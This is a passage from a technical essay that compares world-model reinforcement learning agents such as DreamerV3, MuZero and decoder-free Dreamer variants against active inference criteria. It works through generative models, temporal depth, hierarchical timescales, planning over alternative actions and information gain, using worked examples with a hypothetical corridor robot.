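R2-Dreamer, by Morihira and colleagues, matches each latent state to the embedding of the current image. A simple layer converts the latent state into a vector the same size as the embedding. The loss is low when each number in that vector correlates with the corresponding number in the embedding and with no others. If the latent state were the same for every image, it could not correlate with anything, so the loss would be high. R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 simulated control tasks and 50 tasks with a robot arm. It did much better than DreamerV3 on five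 tasks in which the researchers had shrunk important objects, such as a ball reduced to a twelfth of its usual size. Training for a million steps took 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for the researchers' own version of DreamerV3.

*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky et al., 2026) introduced NE-Dreamer, which uses a transformer to predict the next embedding from the history of latent states and actions. On four tasks that require remembering and finding things in 3D rooms, it clearly outperformed both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer with the same model size and amount of experience. It matched DreamerV3 on the standard control tasks. Training it to match the current embedding instead removed nearly all of its advantage in the 3D rooms.

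| Agent | Replacement for reconstruction | Results compared with DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | Predict the next embedding from memory | Crafter: score 16.2% and 14.5%, total reward 9.8 and 11.7 |
| R2-Dreamer | Match the current embedding | 70 standard tasks: similar. Five tasks with tiny objects: much better |
| NE-Dreamer | Predict the next embedding with a transformer | Four memory tasks: much better. Control tasks: similar |

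Bredis and colleagues also froze the trained agents and fitted a new decoder to reconstruct images from their latent states. In the examples they show, NE-Dreamer's states preserved objects and the layout of the room over time. With DreamerV3, which had been trained with a decoder, important objects appeared in one reconstruction and faded in later ones. So an agent trained without a decoder can hold more lasting information about what it has seen than an agent trained with one.

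Some evidence favors keeping the decoder. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a robot's policy improved more when its world model learned to reconstruct images. The paper contrasts this with LeWorldModel, an agent that planned better without a decoder, and suggests that planning benefits from compact latent states while policy learning benefits from richer ones. But the three Dreamers above also train their policies in imagination and mostly do as well without a decoder, so the difference between planning and policy learning can't be the whole explanation.

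### Joint-embedding models and the word "generative"

Predicting embeddings instead of observations is the central idea of joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. Their advocates don't present them as generative models. *Delta-JEPA* (2026), which builds on the design, calls JEPAs "non-generative predictive models" and argues that planning needs accurate predictions of what different actions lead to, not realistic images. By "generative" they mean producing observations, which is also what the likelihood does in active inference, so their usage supports the strict reading.

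One could argue that such models are still generative by counting the embedding as the observation. The loss in Dreamer-CDP depends on the angle between the predicted and actual embeddings, and equals, up to constants, the negative log-likelihood of a bell-shaped distribution over directions. *VJEPA* (2026) explicitly predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next embedding.

The agent's own encoder produces the embedding, so the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same embedding. EfficientZero's consistency loss has the same problem. Learning can't change an image or a reward in this way. The extra terms that prevent this collapse must therefore serve part of the function of a likelihood.

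*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) examines when a loss with terms that keep the embeddings spread out is a valid variational free energy. The natural measure of spread is entropy, which is hard to compute. VICReg, a common method, uses an estimate that is never below the true entropy. For instance, it gives points spread evenly through a cube the same score as a Gaussian cloud with the same variance, although the cube's entropy is about 0.18 nats lower per dimension. Training can therefore raise the estimate without raising the entropy, so the loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on surprise. SIGReg instead pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution, whose entropy has an exact formula. Arnez and Gomez-Villa prove that the loss is then a valid free energy, given unlimited data and an encoder with a fixed amount of noise.

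Real JEPA encoders have no such noise, and the two researchers call it an interpretive device. The generative model they attribute to a JEPA also contains a likelihood over observations, but they supply that likelihood in their analysis, and no network in the agent computes it. Their result shows that an agent can learn by minimizing a free energy without being able to generate an observation, but it doesn't cover the losses of the three Dreamers. *Var-JEPA* (2026) more directly turns a JEPA into a generative model by having it reconstruct observations again.

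### If the decoder settles the matter

DreamerV3 and Dreamer-CDP share most of their design and have similar scores on Crafter. If a decoder is what makes a model generative, DreamerV3 has a generative model and Dreamer-CDP doesn't. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation (2026)* presents the losses of DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer as three alternatives for training the same kind of recurrent model, which makes the choice of whether to use a decoder seem even more minor.

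DreamerV3 needs its decoder only while its world model is learning, so an engineer could delete the decoder from a trained DreamerV3 without changing any of its actions. On the strict reading, though, this would remove the agent's generative model. The decoder that Bredis and colleagues trained afterwards would likewise give NE-Dreamer a generative model that it never uses.

A strict reader can reply that Friston's criterion concerns what is inside a system, and that systems can behave alike for different reasons. This is a fair reply to the comparison between DreamerV3 and Dreamer-CDP, but a weaker one to the deletion, which leaves every computation behind the agent's choices intact. The charging robot uses its likelihood in each decision, first to infer where it is and then to predict what it would see. DreamerV3 has an observation likelihood but chooses its actions without it. Its encoder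 infers the state, and it uses predicted rewards and values in place of predicted observations. The deletion is therefore as much a problem for Dreamer's claim to a generative model of Friston's kind as it is for the strict reading.

The strict reading is still the best account of what "generative model" means in active inference, and MuZero doesn't have one in that sense. But whether a model has a decoder is too crude a test of how an agent chooses. It is more informative to ask how much the model predicts of what the agent receives from its environment. DreamerV3 predicts images and rewards. The Dreamers without decoders predict rewards and either predict or match a learned summary of the images. MuZero predicts only rewards in Atari and only who will win in chess.

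## How far the learned models reach in time

DreamerV3 predicts far more of what it will observe than MuZero does, but Friston's criterion also concerns how far ahead a model predicts. Researchers use "temporal depth" and related phrases for several properties, two of which *'Seeing the Dark'* (Limanowski and Friston, 2018) separates. Temporal thickness is how far into the future and the past an agent can project its course of action and the consequences. Temporal stability is how slowly the higher levels of a hierarchical model change. The paper links the degree of consciousness to thickness, because thickness concerns what the agent could do, whereas stability concerns what stays the same in the world.

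MuZero and Dreamer also learn values, which depend on rewards far later than the steps their models simulate. Their reach in time can therefore be measured in four ways: the length of the rollouts, how far the value function extends beyond them, the memory of the past (including whether later evidence can revise earlier beliefs), and the number of levels that run at different speeds.

| | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
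|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 5 steps in training, about 15 when searching in Pong | 15 steps in training, none when acting |
| Reach of the value function | About 333 steps in Atari, the whole game in chess and Go | About 333 steps |
| Memory of the past | 32 screens in Atari, 8 positions in Go, 100 in chess | No fixed limit |
| Revises its beliefs about earlier moments | No | No |
| Levels at different speeds | One | One |

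### The length of a rollout

A step lasts as long as one action, which varies between tasks. In Atari, both agents choose an action every four frames, and the games run at 60 frames per second. Dreamer's fifteen-step rollouts cover one second, and the five steps of MuZero's training rollouts cover a third of a second. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 acts 20 times per second, so its rollouts cover three-quarters of a second. In Go, each step is a move, and five moves can decide a fight over part of the board.

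MuZero's search goes further ahead than its training rollouts. Guei and colleagues found that it reached an average depth of about 15 steps in Pong with the usual 50 simulations. In Go and Gomoku, which offer many more moves, the search needed 400 simulations to reach the same depth and more than 10,000 to reach 30 steps.

Whether the extra depth helps depends on the model's accuracy. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move in Go, a hundred times longer than in training, and it still matched AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator. In Atari, its scores improved only up to about 100 simulations and then declined slightly. Guei and colleagues found that scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, while play in Go and Gomoku kept improving.

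Dreamer's model can also run longer than the 15 steps its actor trains on. In examples from Hafner and colleagues, it receives five images of a maze or a walking robot and then predicts the next 45 from the actions alone. The predicted videos look plausible, but they don't establish that the model preserves every detail that matters to the agent for that long.

### What the value function adds

DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997, as MuZero does in Atari. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would then have a value of

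1 + 0.997 + 0.997² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 333

This number, called the effective horizon, is a rough measure of how far ahead the agent's values extend. It isn't a cutoff, since a reward 333 steps away still counts for 37% of its size.

| Steps ahead | Weight of a reward at that distance | Share of the value from rewards up to that point, if rewards are steady |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.985 | 1.5% |
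| 15 | 0.956 | 4.4% |
| 333 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

If rewards are steady, a 15-step rollout therefore contains less than a twentieth of the return the agent is trained to maximize. The rest comes from the value estimate at the end of the rollout.

The value function can learn about rewards beyond the end of a rollout because each estimate is trained partly on the estimated values of later states. Suppose the corridor robot trains like Dreamer and the charger is 300 steps away. At first, only rollouts that start within 15 steps of the charger include its reward, so only those states gain value. Rollouts that start up to 30 steps away can then end in states that already have value. After about 20 rounds of this, the charger affects the value of the robot's starting point. MuZero doesn't need this in board games because it trains every position's value directly on the final result,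 without discounting.

Even 333 steps is only about 22 seconds of Atari or 17 seconds of Minecraft. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 steps, to obtain a diamond, and a reward that far away has a discounted value of effectively zero. DreamerV3 can still learn to find diamonds because Hafner and colleagues also reward it for each of the eleven items that lead up to one. At the start of an episode, its values favor collecting a log.

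Whether the value function adds temporal depth depends on whether a single number that summarizes the future also represents it. One reason to think it does is that a well-trained value rises when a distant reward becomes more likely, and the agent's choices change accordingly. But the value doesn't separate how likely a reward is from how far away it is. For the robot, a value of 0.5 could mean a guaranteed reward of 1 about 230 steps away, or an even chance of the same reward on the next step. The value also contains nothing about what the robot would do or see before reaching the reward.

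DreamerV3's critic retains a little more information, because it predicts a probability distribution over returns. It can distinguish a certain return of 0.5 from an even chance of 0 or 1 on the next step. But Dreamer reduces this distribution to its average when it computes values. Each imagined return also ends with one of these averages, so the distribution contains little information about gambles far beyond the rollout.

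A better reason for not counting values as temporal depth is that model-free agents have them too. PPO, the model-free method that Hafner and colleagues compared with DreamerV3, used the same discount factor, and Schrittwieser and colleagues took MuZero's from R2D2, another model-free agent. If values counted, PPO and R2D2 would have as much temporal depth as MuZero and Dreamer, even though they don't predict future states. It seems better to say that the value function makes an agent's choices sensitive to the distant future but doesn't extend the agent's model that far. In Limanowski and Friston's terms, none of these agents projects a course of action over 333 steps.

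### Memory and hindsight

Friston expects a system with a thick model to revise its beliefs about the past. Discrete active inference agents can do this because they hold a belief about the hidden state at each moment their model covers, and a new observation can change any of these beliefs. Suppose the corridor robot has seen the glow on the left wall and is 90% confident that it came directly from a charger in the left arm. It turns left, and its camera shows an empty arm. If the camera is right 95% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 32%. The robot should now believe, at odds of about two to one, that the glow it saw at the fork was a reflection.

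MuZero computes a new latent state before each move from a fixed window of recent observations, which covers about two seconds in Atari. A new screen can therefore change the interpretation of older screens in the window, but observations that have left the window are lost. This limit matters little in Go, where the current board shows almost everything relevant, but a robot with the same window would have no record of a glow its camera picked up 40 steps ago.

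Dreamer's sequence model has no fixed limit on how long it can retain information, but DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 steps. Each sequence starts from a stored latent state, so older information can carry over. However, training doesn't directly optimize the model to keep information for longer than 64 steps.

The encoder infers only the present state and does not revise its estimates of earlier ones. After finding the left arm empty, Dreamer could record in its memory that the charger must be on the right, or even that the glow was a reflection, if this helped it predict later images. But it keeps no separate, correctable belief about the moment at the fork.

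Both agents revisit their past during training. MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again, and DreamerV3 recomputes the latent states of stored sequences and saves the new versions. The results can differ because the networks have improved since. However, each latent state still depends only on what the agent had observed up to that moment, so this is not hindsight in Friston's sense. Later rewards affect MuZero's value targets, but they change the network's later predictions, not its beliefs about a particular past event.

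Neither agent therefore has the full backward reach that Friston describes, although this is a fairly minor failure, since planning doesn't depend on it.

### How predictions decay

A long rollout adds little depth if its last states no longer contain anything useful. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues studied this in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), using small MuZero agents whose latent states had only four or eight numbers, few enough to plot. One of their tasks was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. For the same series of actions, they compared the latent states that the representation function computed from the real observations with those that the dynamics function predicted from the first observation alone.

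The predicted states diverged from the encoded ones and often ended up in a completely different region. MuZero's loss doesn't require the two to match. De Vries and colleagues warned that the mismatch could make planning unstable, and added a loss that pulled the predicted states towards the encoded ones, much as EfficientZero's consistency loss does. This sped up learning in MountainCar but didn't help in CartPole, a pole-balancing task where rewards are frequent.

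They also tested the agents "blindfolded", letting them see the real state of MountainCar only once every so many steps and rely on their predictions in between. All the MuZero agents still solved the task with ten steps between observations, although they had trained on rollouts of only three. One agent with the additional loss solved it with 200. These results come from a single run of each agent on a very simple task, but they show that predicted states can diverge from encoded ones and still be useful. This is probably because MuZero trains its prediction function on both kinds of state, so it can learn to use both.

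Errors in individual predictions may also matter less than they seem to, because the search averages many of them. Guei and colleagues found that in Go, MuZero's values became less accurate further into a rollout, but some were too high and others too low, so averaging over 15 steps removed much of the error. In Pong, the errors did not cancel out but stayed within a limited range.

A more worrying result comes from a model like Dreamer's. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent state-space model on recordings of expert driving in a simulator. Unlike Dreamer, their agent had no actor and planned at each step by scoring imagined rollouts with a version of expected free energy. They trained an additional network, a probe, to detect obstacles ahead from the latent state, and applied it to the posterior state, which includes the current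 image, and to the prior states the model imagined from there.

The probe's accuracy was measured by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle than to a randomly chosen scene without one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

| Latent state | AUC of the obstacle probe |
|---|---|
| Posterior state | 0.85 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.79 |
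| After 5 | 0.77 |
| After 10 | 0.74 |
| After 15 | 0.71 |

Losing information over time can be useful. In the model of binocular rivalry by Whyte and colleagues, the agent's growing uncertainty about a neglected picture gives it a reason to look again. Kwon and colleagues' planner had a similar safeguard, using disagreement among five networks' predictions of what would come next as a sign of uncertainty. But this disagreement was no better than chance at telling rollouts with obstacles from those without (an AUC of 0.52 after one step). The five networks seem to have lost information about the obstacles in the same way, so their disagreement gave the planner no sign that anything was missing.

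Kwon and colleagues trained only one world model, so another training run might give different numbers. They also trained the probe only on posterior states. If imagined states encode obstacles differently, the probe could miss information that is still there, and the results from MuZero show that such a mismatch can be harmless. Kwon and colleagues reply that a constant mismatch would lower the AUC only at the first step, whereas the AUC kept falling. But nearly half of the fall occurred at the first step, and a mismatch could also grow during a rollout, as the diverging paths in MountainCar suggest. They also had no record of whether an obstacle should still have been ahead at each imagined step. They acknowledge that a probe trained on imagined states would be a better test.

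The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the system supplied their coordinates and none when it had to rely on its camera. But the researchers removed six aids at once for the camera test, including one that steered the car directly, so the imagined states may not be the only cause of the failure.

If the result holds up, a rollout is less deep than its nominal length suggests, and how much less depends on what the model is predicting. A model might predict the curve of the road well for 15 steps but lose track of a parked car after one or two. Whether this happens in DreamerV3 is an open question.

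### Adding slower levels

Standard MuZero has one dynamics function and Dreamer has one sequence model, and both advance one action at a time. As *The graphical brain* explains, a single-level model has only one timescale, which depends on the length of the plans it considers. A hierarchical model, such as the one behind the simulated reader, has a different timescale at each level. For the corridor robot, the upper level might represent "fetching a charge from the left arm" while the lower level represents each move.

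*Learning World Models With Hierarchical Temporal Abstractions* (2024) describes reliance on a single timescale as a significant limitation of most world models. To see why, suppose the charger is 60 moves away and each one-move prediction has a 98% chance of keeping its location right. After 60 predictions, there is only a 30% chance that the location is still right. An upper level that covers ten moves at a time needs only six predictions. Even if each of them were right only 95% of the time, there would be a 74% chance that the location would still be right at the end.

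Engineers have added slower levels in several ways. The Clockwork VAE (2021), a video prediction model that Hafner helped develop, has a stack of levels in which each higher one updates less often, at fixed intervals. *Bayesian sense of time in biological and artificial brains* (2022) points out that a model with fixed intervals can't divide experience where events begin and end. The robot's upper level, for example, might update halfway through a turn. THICK (2024) avoids this problem by training part of its memory to change rarely, and its upper level learns to predict the situations in which the next change will occur.

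Director (2022), also by Hafner and others, keeps Dreamer's single-level model but divides the policy in two. A manager sets a new goal every few steps, and a worker learns to reach it. The manager therefore makes decisions on a slower timescale, but the model still predicts one step at a time.

Several more recent systems do make predictions on more than one timescale. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a second model that predicts the result of a variable-length sequence of actions. Both models use the same latent space, so a planner can use the second to choose a distant state and the first to work out how to get there. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) uses one model for both purposes. It can predict in a single computation where the agent will be after pursuing a subgoal for many steps, and the size of the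 jump in latent space reflects how long the agent takes to get there. Active inference researchers are working on similar designs, and *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) uses a hierarchical world model to control a physical robot.

The clearest evidence that slower levels help comes from *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which compares joint-embedding models with two or three levels to a single-level version in four simulated environments. In one, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze using images. The top level plans a route to the final goal in the most abstract latent space, and the lower levels plan in more detail. Three levels increased the success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computing power for planning. Further tests suggested that both the longer time steps and the more abstract goals contributed.

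Hierarchy and thickness are separate properties, as Limanowski and Friston argue, but these results suggest that an engineered agent may need hierarchy to get much thickness. Zhang and colleagues found that the higher levels can predict further ahead partly because they discard details that change quickly and unpredictably, which means they predict less of what the agent will observe.

### Dreamer's discrete variables

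Whyte and colleagues require conscious beliefs to be discrete and to change more slowly than sensation. DreamerV3's latent state includes discrete variables, but they don't seem to form a slow level. The model draws new values for all of them at every step, which is 15 times per second in Atari, and uses them to reconstruct details such as the position of a ball. Information that has to last is more likely to be in the model's memory, which is continuous.

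A variable that is redrawn at every step can still change slowly, because the new value can be the same as the old one. The states in the rivalry model can also change at every step, but they persist about 69% of the time. One of Dreamer's variables could encode "in the left arm" and keep the same value for fifty steps. The loss slightly favors this, since a constant value is easy to predict.

DreamerV3 mixes 1% of randomness into its beliefs, which makes it harder for a variable to keep its value. Even if the network were certain of the value, the variable would change by accident about once in a hundred steps, so it would get through fifty steps without an error only 61% of the time. The memory could restore the right value at the next step, so the memory is again the more stable part. Researchers could check how slow the variables are by recording how long each one keeps its value while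 Dreamer plays.

A few slow variables would not be enough to give Dreamer the structure that Whyte and colleagues describe, in which the slower discrete beliefs, not the fast estimates, guide the choice among sequences of actions. Dreamer's actor receives the memory and all the discrete variables together, so a detail like the wall's brightness can affect the next action as directly as a belief about which arm the agent is in.

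## Whether the agents compare alternative futures, and by what score

Friston's criterion requires a model to contain several possible futures, not just one that extends far ahead. An agent meets it if, from the same state, it predicts what would follow from different actions and evaluates more than one of them in order to choose.

To compare actions, an agent needs to predict what would happen if it took each one. This can differ from what usually follows an action, because the agent's actions usually depend on what it has seen. Suppose the corridor robot always turns towards the glow on the wall. It then finds the charger on 90% of its left turns, and a model trained on this experience could correctly predict that its next left turn has a 90% chance of success. But if the camera failed, a left turn would succeed only 70% of the time, because the charger is in the left arm 70% of the time.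 The robot's usual left turns succeed more often because it makes them only when it sees the glow on the left. To choose between left and right without seeing the glow, it needs the 70% figure.

Researchers in causal inference mark this difference with a "do" operator, which means that an action is set deliberately, regardless of what would normally have led to it. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) uses the operator to rebuild the mathematics of active inference. MuZero's mistake about the colored lamp came from the same confusion, because its model assigned to the sequence "left, forward" rewards that the robot had earned only by looking first.

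MuZero and Dreamer both feed the action into their models, so they can compute several futures from one latent state. They differ in which futures they compute and how they compare them.

### The actions MuZero tries

MuZero's search tree branches over actions, and MuZero chooses among them by comparing predicted rewards and values. But it searches only a tiny fraction of the possible action sequences. An Atari game with 18 actions has 18⁵ = 1,889,568 sequences of five actions. MuZero runs 50 simulations per move, and each adds one imagined state, so it can evaluate fewer than three in every 100,000 of these sequences.

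The policy network largely determines which ones. Suppose it gives some action a probability of 1%. After 49 simulations, the search formula gives that action, if it is still untried, a score of 1.25 × 0.01 × 7, or about 0.09. Any action with a higher average return, on MuZero's scale from 0 to 1, comes first. The unlikely action may therefore go through the whole search without a single simulation. (During training, MuZero adds noise to the probabilities for the first move, which gives such actions more of a chance.)

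Selective search should not disqualify MuZero, because active inference agents also search selectively. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) simulate a rat planning a route through a grid of 64 squares, with five possible moves at each step. They count about 10 billion potential paths over four moves, treating each combination of move and square as a separate branch, but the rat usually evaluates only several hundred. It abandons a branch once the probability of an action or an outcome falls below 1/16. Hafner, Dreamer's lead author, co-wrote the paper.

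### MuZero's errors about unfamiliar actions

A more serious doubt is whether MuZero's predictions about actions it rarely takes are accurate. Jinke He and colleagues tested this in three environments without randomness or hidden information: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they added up the discounted rewards that the real environment would give and compared the total with the one MuZero's model predicted. This comparison leaves out the value network, so it measures only the model's error.

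The errors for actions the agent itself would choose were close to zero over short sequences and grew steadily with length, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. A fully value-equivalent model would make no such errors, so MuZero's model is not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

He et al. then evaluated every sequence of a fixed length, such as all 256 sequences of eight moves in Cart Pole, and ranked them by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. This pattern held in all three environments and at different stages of training. It became clearer as training went on, perhaps because MuZero's behavior became more predictable.

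Many of these sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose, so errors about them might be harmless. He and colleagues therefore also used models from early in training to evaluate policies that the same agents learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Errors about later policies matter more because the search is meant to find improvements. If the model assigns a low value to a better way of playing, searching deeper in that model won't reveal it.

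The last experiment tested how much the model contributes to planning. He et al. replaced the value network's estimates at the ends of branches with random rollouts in the model. They ran the search both with the policy network's guidance and with all actions treated as equally likely.

| Environment | Search guided by the policy network | Unguided search |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Better than the policy network alone | Works to some extent |
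| Lunar Lander | Better than the policy network alone | Fails completely |
| Breakout | No better than the policy network alone | Fails completely |

Even in Cart Pole, unguided search did much worse with the learned model than with a perfect simulator. Besides saving time, the policy network keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well. As a result, He and colleagues measured smaller errors along the branches explored in Cart Pole when the policy network guided the search. They speculate that MuZero succeeds less because it plans than because its model gives it a more powerful way to compute values and policies.

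The evidence does not fully support the conclusion that MuZero considers little beyond what it was going to do anyway. With its value network in place, MuZero played substantially better with search than without it in all three environments. He et al. point out that much of this improvement may come from the value network. But during search, the value network evaluates the states that the model predicts for different actions, so MuZero would still be comparing imagined consequences, though less distant ones. In Go, MuZero also kept up with AlphaZero in much longer searches than it had trained with, which would be very unlikely if its model were useless outside the agent's habits.

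MuZero seems better described as "narrow" than "shallow", because it compares several actions near its current policy but its predictions become less reliable further away. Some of these errors should correct themselves. When the model overrates an unusual action, the search tends to pick it, and the disappointing result becomes training data. But MuZero may never try an action that its model underrates, so that error can persist. For example, a robot whose model wrongly predicts a wall in the right arm of a maze would still compare both arms, but it could keep rejecting the right one for as long as it runs.

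### How Dreamer compares actions

In each rollout, DreamerV3 samples one action per step from its actor instead of building a tree. A rollout that turns right at the fork therefore contains nothing about the left arm, and the comparison between the two arms comes from the critic.

In the earlier example, turning right returned 0.78, turning left returned 0.2, and the actor turned left 60% of the time. Once the critic has learned the average return at the fork, its estimate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.78, or about 0.43. Each action is therefore compared with a weighted average of both actions' returns. Turning right returns 0.35 more than this average, and turning left returns 0.23 less.

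Two rollouts from the same state can differ because of their actions or because the dynamics predictor sampled different futures, so this comparison requires averaging over many rollouts. The comparison also depends on the current policy, as MuZero's does. If the actor turns right at the fork only 1% of the time, about one in a hundred rollouts from there enters the right arm. The bonus for random choices helps keep this share from falling to zero.

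The first Dreamer learned by calculating gradients through its model, which compare an action only with slightly different ones. Suppose the robot is steering at an angle of 20 degrees, the best angle is 30, and the return falls by the square of the difference. The slope at 20 degrees is 2 × (30 − 20) = 20 per degree, so a slightly larger angle would do better. The agent can calculate this from a single rollout, without imagining one at any other angle. If the robot is steering around the left side of a pillar, the gradient can improve that route but carries no information about the one on the right. Sampled returns, which DreamerV3 uses, can reveal the other route if the actor samples it.

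Some active inference agents now learn from gradients, as Dreamer does. In *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments*, Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2025) contrast MuZero's tree search with Dreamer's gradients and build an agent that uses gradients of expected free energy. Its model takes the policy network's parameters as input and predicts, in a single computation, the situation many steps later if the agent keeps that policy. The gradient then shows how to change the policy. The agent therefore compares slightly different ways of behaving over the whole period, not different actions at one moment. The policy network chooses actions without a search. The agent was tested in a simulated industrial system where actions take a long time to have an effect.

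Over the course of training, Dreamer therefore evaluates different actions by their imagined results, and the results change what it does. But it spreads the comparison over many updates, so it may never evaluate both arms of the corridor at the same time.

### Preferences and information gain

MuZero and Dreamer score futures by reward, while active inference agents use expected free energy. For one future moment under a given plan, it is

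G = −E[ln p(o)] − E[KL(q(s|o) ‖ q(s))]

where lower is better and E is the average over the observations that the model predicts. In the first term, p(o) is the distribution of observations that the agent prefers. In the second, q(s) is the agent's predicted belief about the hidden state before the observation, and q(s|o) is its belief afterwards. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) labels the two terms utility and information gain. Adding up G over future moments gives the score of the plan.

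The same quantity can also be written as risk plus ambiguity. Risk is the difference between the states the agent predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew the state. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, compare an agent's tendency to avoid ambiguity to the streetlight effect. Someone who has lost their keys at night looks first under the streetlight, because the light lets them see whether the keys are there.

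Suppose the robot at the fork can point its camera at the wall, where the glow appears, or at the ceiling. It has no preference for either view, so the two choices differ only in information gain. In the table, uncertainty is the entropy of the robot's belief, in nats.

| | Probability | Belief that the charger is on the left | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | | 70% | 0.61 |
| Glow on left wall | 0.62 | 90% | 0.32 |
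| Glow on right wall | 0.38 | 37% | 0.66 |
| Average after looking | | | 0.45 |

A glow on the right would make the robot slightly less certain, because it conflicts with the prior. But on average, looking at the wall reduces uncertainty by 0.16, while looking at the ceiling doesn't reduce it at all. An agent that picks plans with probabilities proportional to e⁻ᴳ would look at the wall 54% of the time. The information term usually has a small effect, which disappears once the agent has nothing left to learn.

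The calculation used the likelihood twice, first to predict how often the glow would fall on each side and then to work out how each result would change the robot's belief. MuZero can do neither, because it has no observation likelihood. Its latent state is also a single point, not a distribution, so there is no uncertainty about the state for an observation to reduce.

In Atari, MuZero outputs a distribution over rewards, but the spread of that distribution doesn't show whether the agent could reduce its uncertainty by looking. An even chance of 0 or 1 could mean that the charger is in one of two places and the agent could look to find out which, or that a coin toss will decide the reward and looking won't help. MuZero's reward distribution is the same in both cases. Stochastic MuZero has a similar limitation. It predicts the probabilities of chance outcomes such as dice rolls, but watching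 a roll teaches the agent nothing of lasting use, because the next one is just as unpredictable.

DreamerV3 has most of the parts needed to estimate how much information a future observation would provide about the state. It could imagine a state, decode it into an image, pass the image to the encoder and measure how far the posterior state moves from the prior state. It doesn't do this, and its actor learns only from rewards and a bonus for random choices.

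### Plan2Explore

Plan2Explore (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) gives Dreamer a substitute for the information term. Alongside the world model, several small networks each learn to predict the next image's embedding from the current latent state and action. During imagination training, the variance among their predictions replaces the reward, so the actor learns to seek out situations where those predictions differ. After exploring this way, the agent can train another actor for a particular task inside the same world model.

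For instance, three networks might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for some feature of a corridor that the robot has never entered. The variance of 0.06 steers the actor toward the corridor. After a few visits, the predictions might be 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and the variance is then too close to zero to have this effect. The same happens if the feature depends on a coin toss, because all three networks eventually predict the same average, even though the outcome stays unpredictable.

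Disagreement approximates how much the agent would learn about its model, not about the current state of the world. Expected free energy can reward both learning about the model, which Friston and colleagues call novelty, and learning about the current state, which they call salience. A robot trained with Plan2Explore would explore a new corridor. But once its networks had learned how often the glow falls on each wall, it would get no bonus for checking where the charger is today. Disagreement can also miss gaps that all the networks share, as Kwon and colleagues found when five networks lost track of the same obstacles.

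### When reward alone makes an agent look

An agent without an information term can still have a reason to gather information. If the robot turns left without looking at the wall, it finds the charger 70% of the time. If it looks first and follows the glow, it succeeds 80% of the time. If looking delays the reward by one move and the discount factor is 0.9, looking is worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. This is slightly more than the 0.70 for turning left immediately, so an agent that maximizes reward should look.

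Looking helps only if the agent plans to respond to what it will see. The fixed plan "look, then turn left" still succeeds on 70% of days, and "look, then turn right" on 30%, so an agent that compares only fixed sequences of actions would find no benefit in looking. Friston and colleagues call planning "sophisticated" if it includes the agent's future beliefs. The agent considers "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that" as well as "what would happen if I did that". Its search tree branches over actions and then over the observations that might follow. At every branch, the agent updates its beliefs and works out its best next action.

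In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove the conditions under which minimizing expected free energy also maximizes reward. They define the agent's preference for a state as proportional to e^(βR), where R is the reward and β sets how strongly the agent prefers higher rewards. If two states have rewards of 0 and 1, the rewarded state gets 73% of the preference when β is 1 and more than 99% when β is 5. As β grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy is also one with the highest expected reward. If several plans tie for the highest expected reward, the agent favors those that keep more future states open and give clearer observations.

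The proof also requires that the agent know the transition probabilities and infer states exactly. Even then, the standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, chooses optimally only when planning one step ahead, because it gives weight to later actions that the agent would not take when the time came. The sophisticated scheme assumes that the agent will take the best action available in each situation it reaches, and it is optimal over any finite number of steps. In this limit it coincides with backward induction, which finds the best last action in every possible situation, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) also notes the sophisticated scheme's close relation to dynamic programming, and *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) proposes a dynamic programming method as an alternative to the scheme's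 forward tree search.

So the information term is unnecessary for getting reward in an ideal case, but no agent that learns from a camera or a screen is in that case. Such an agent doesn't know the transition probabilities at first, and may have to explore before it finds any reward.

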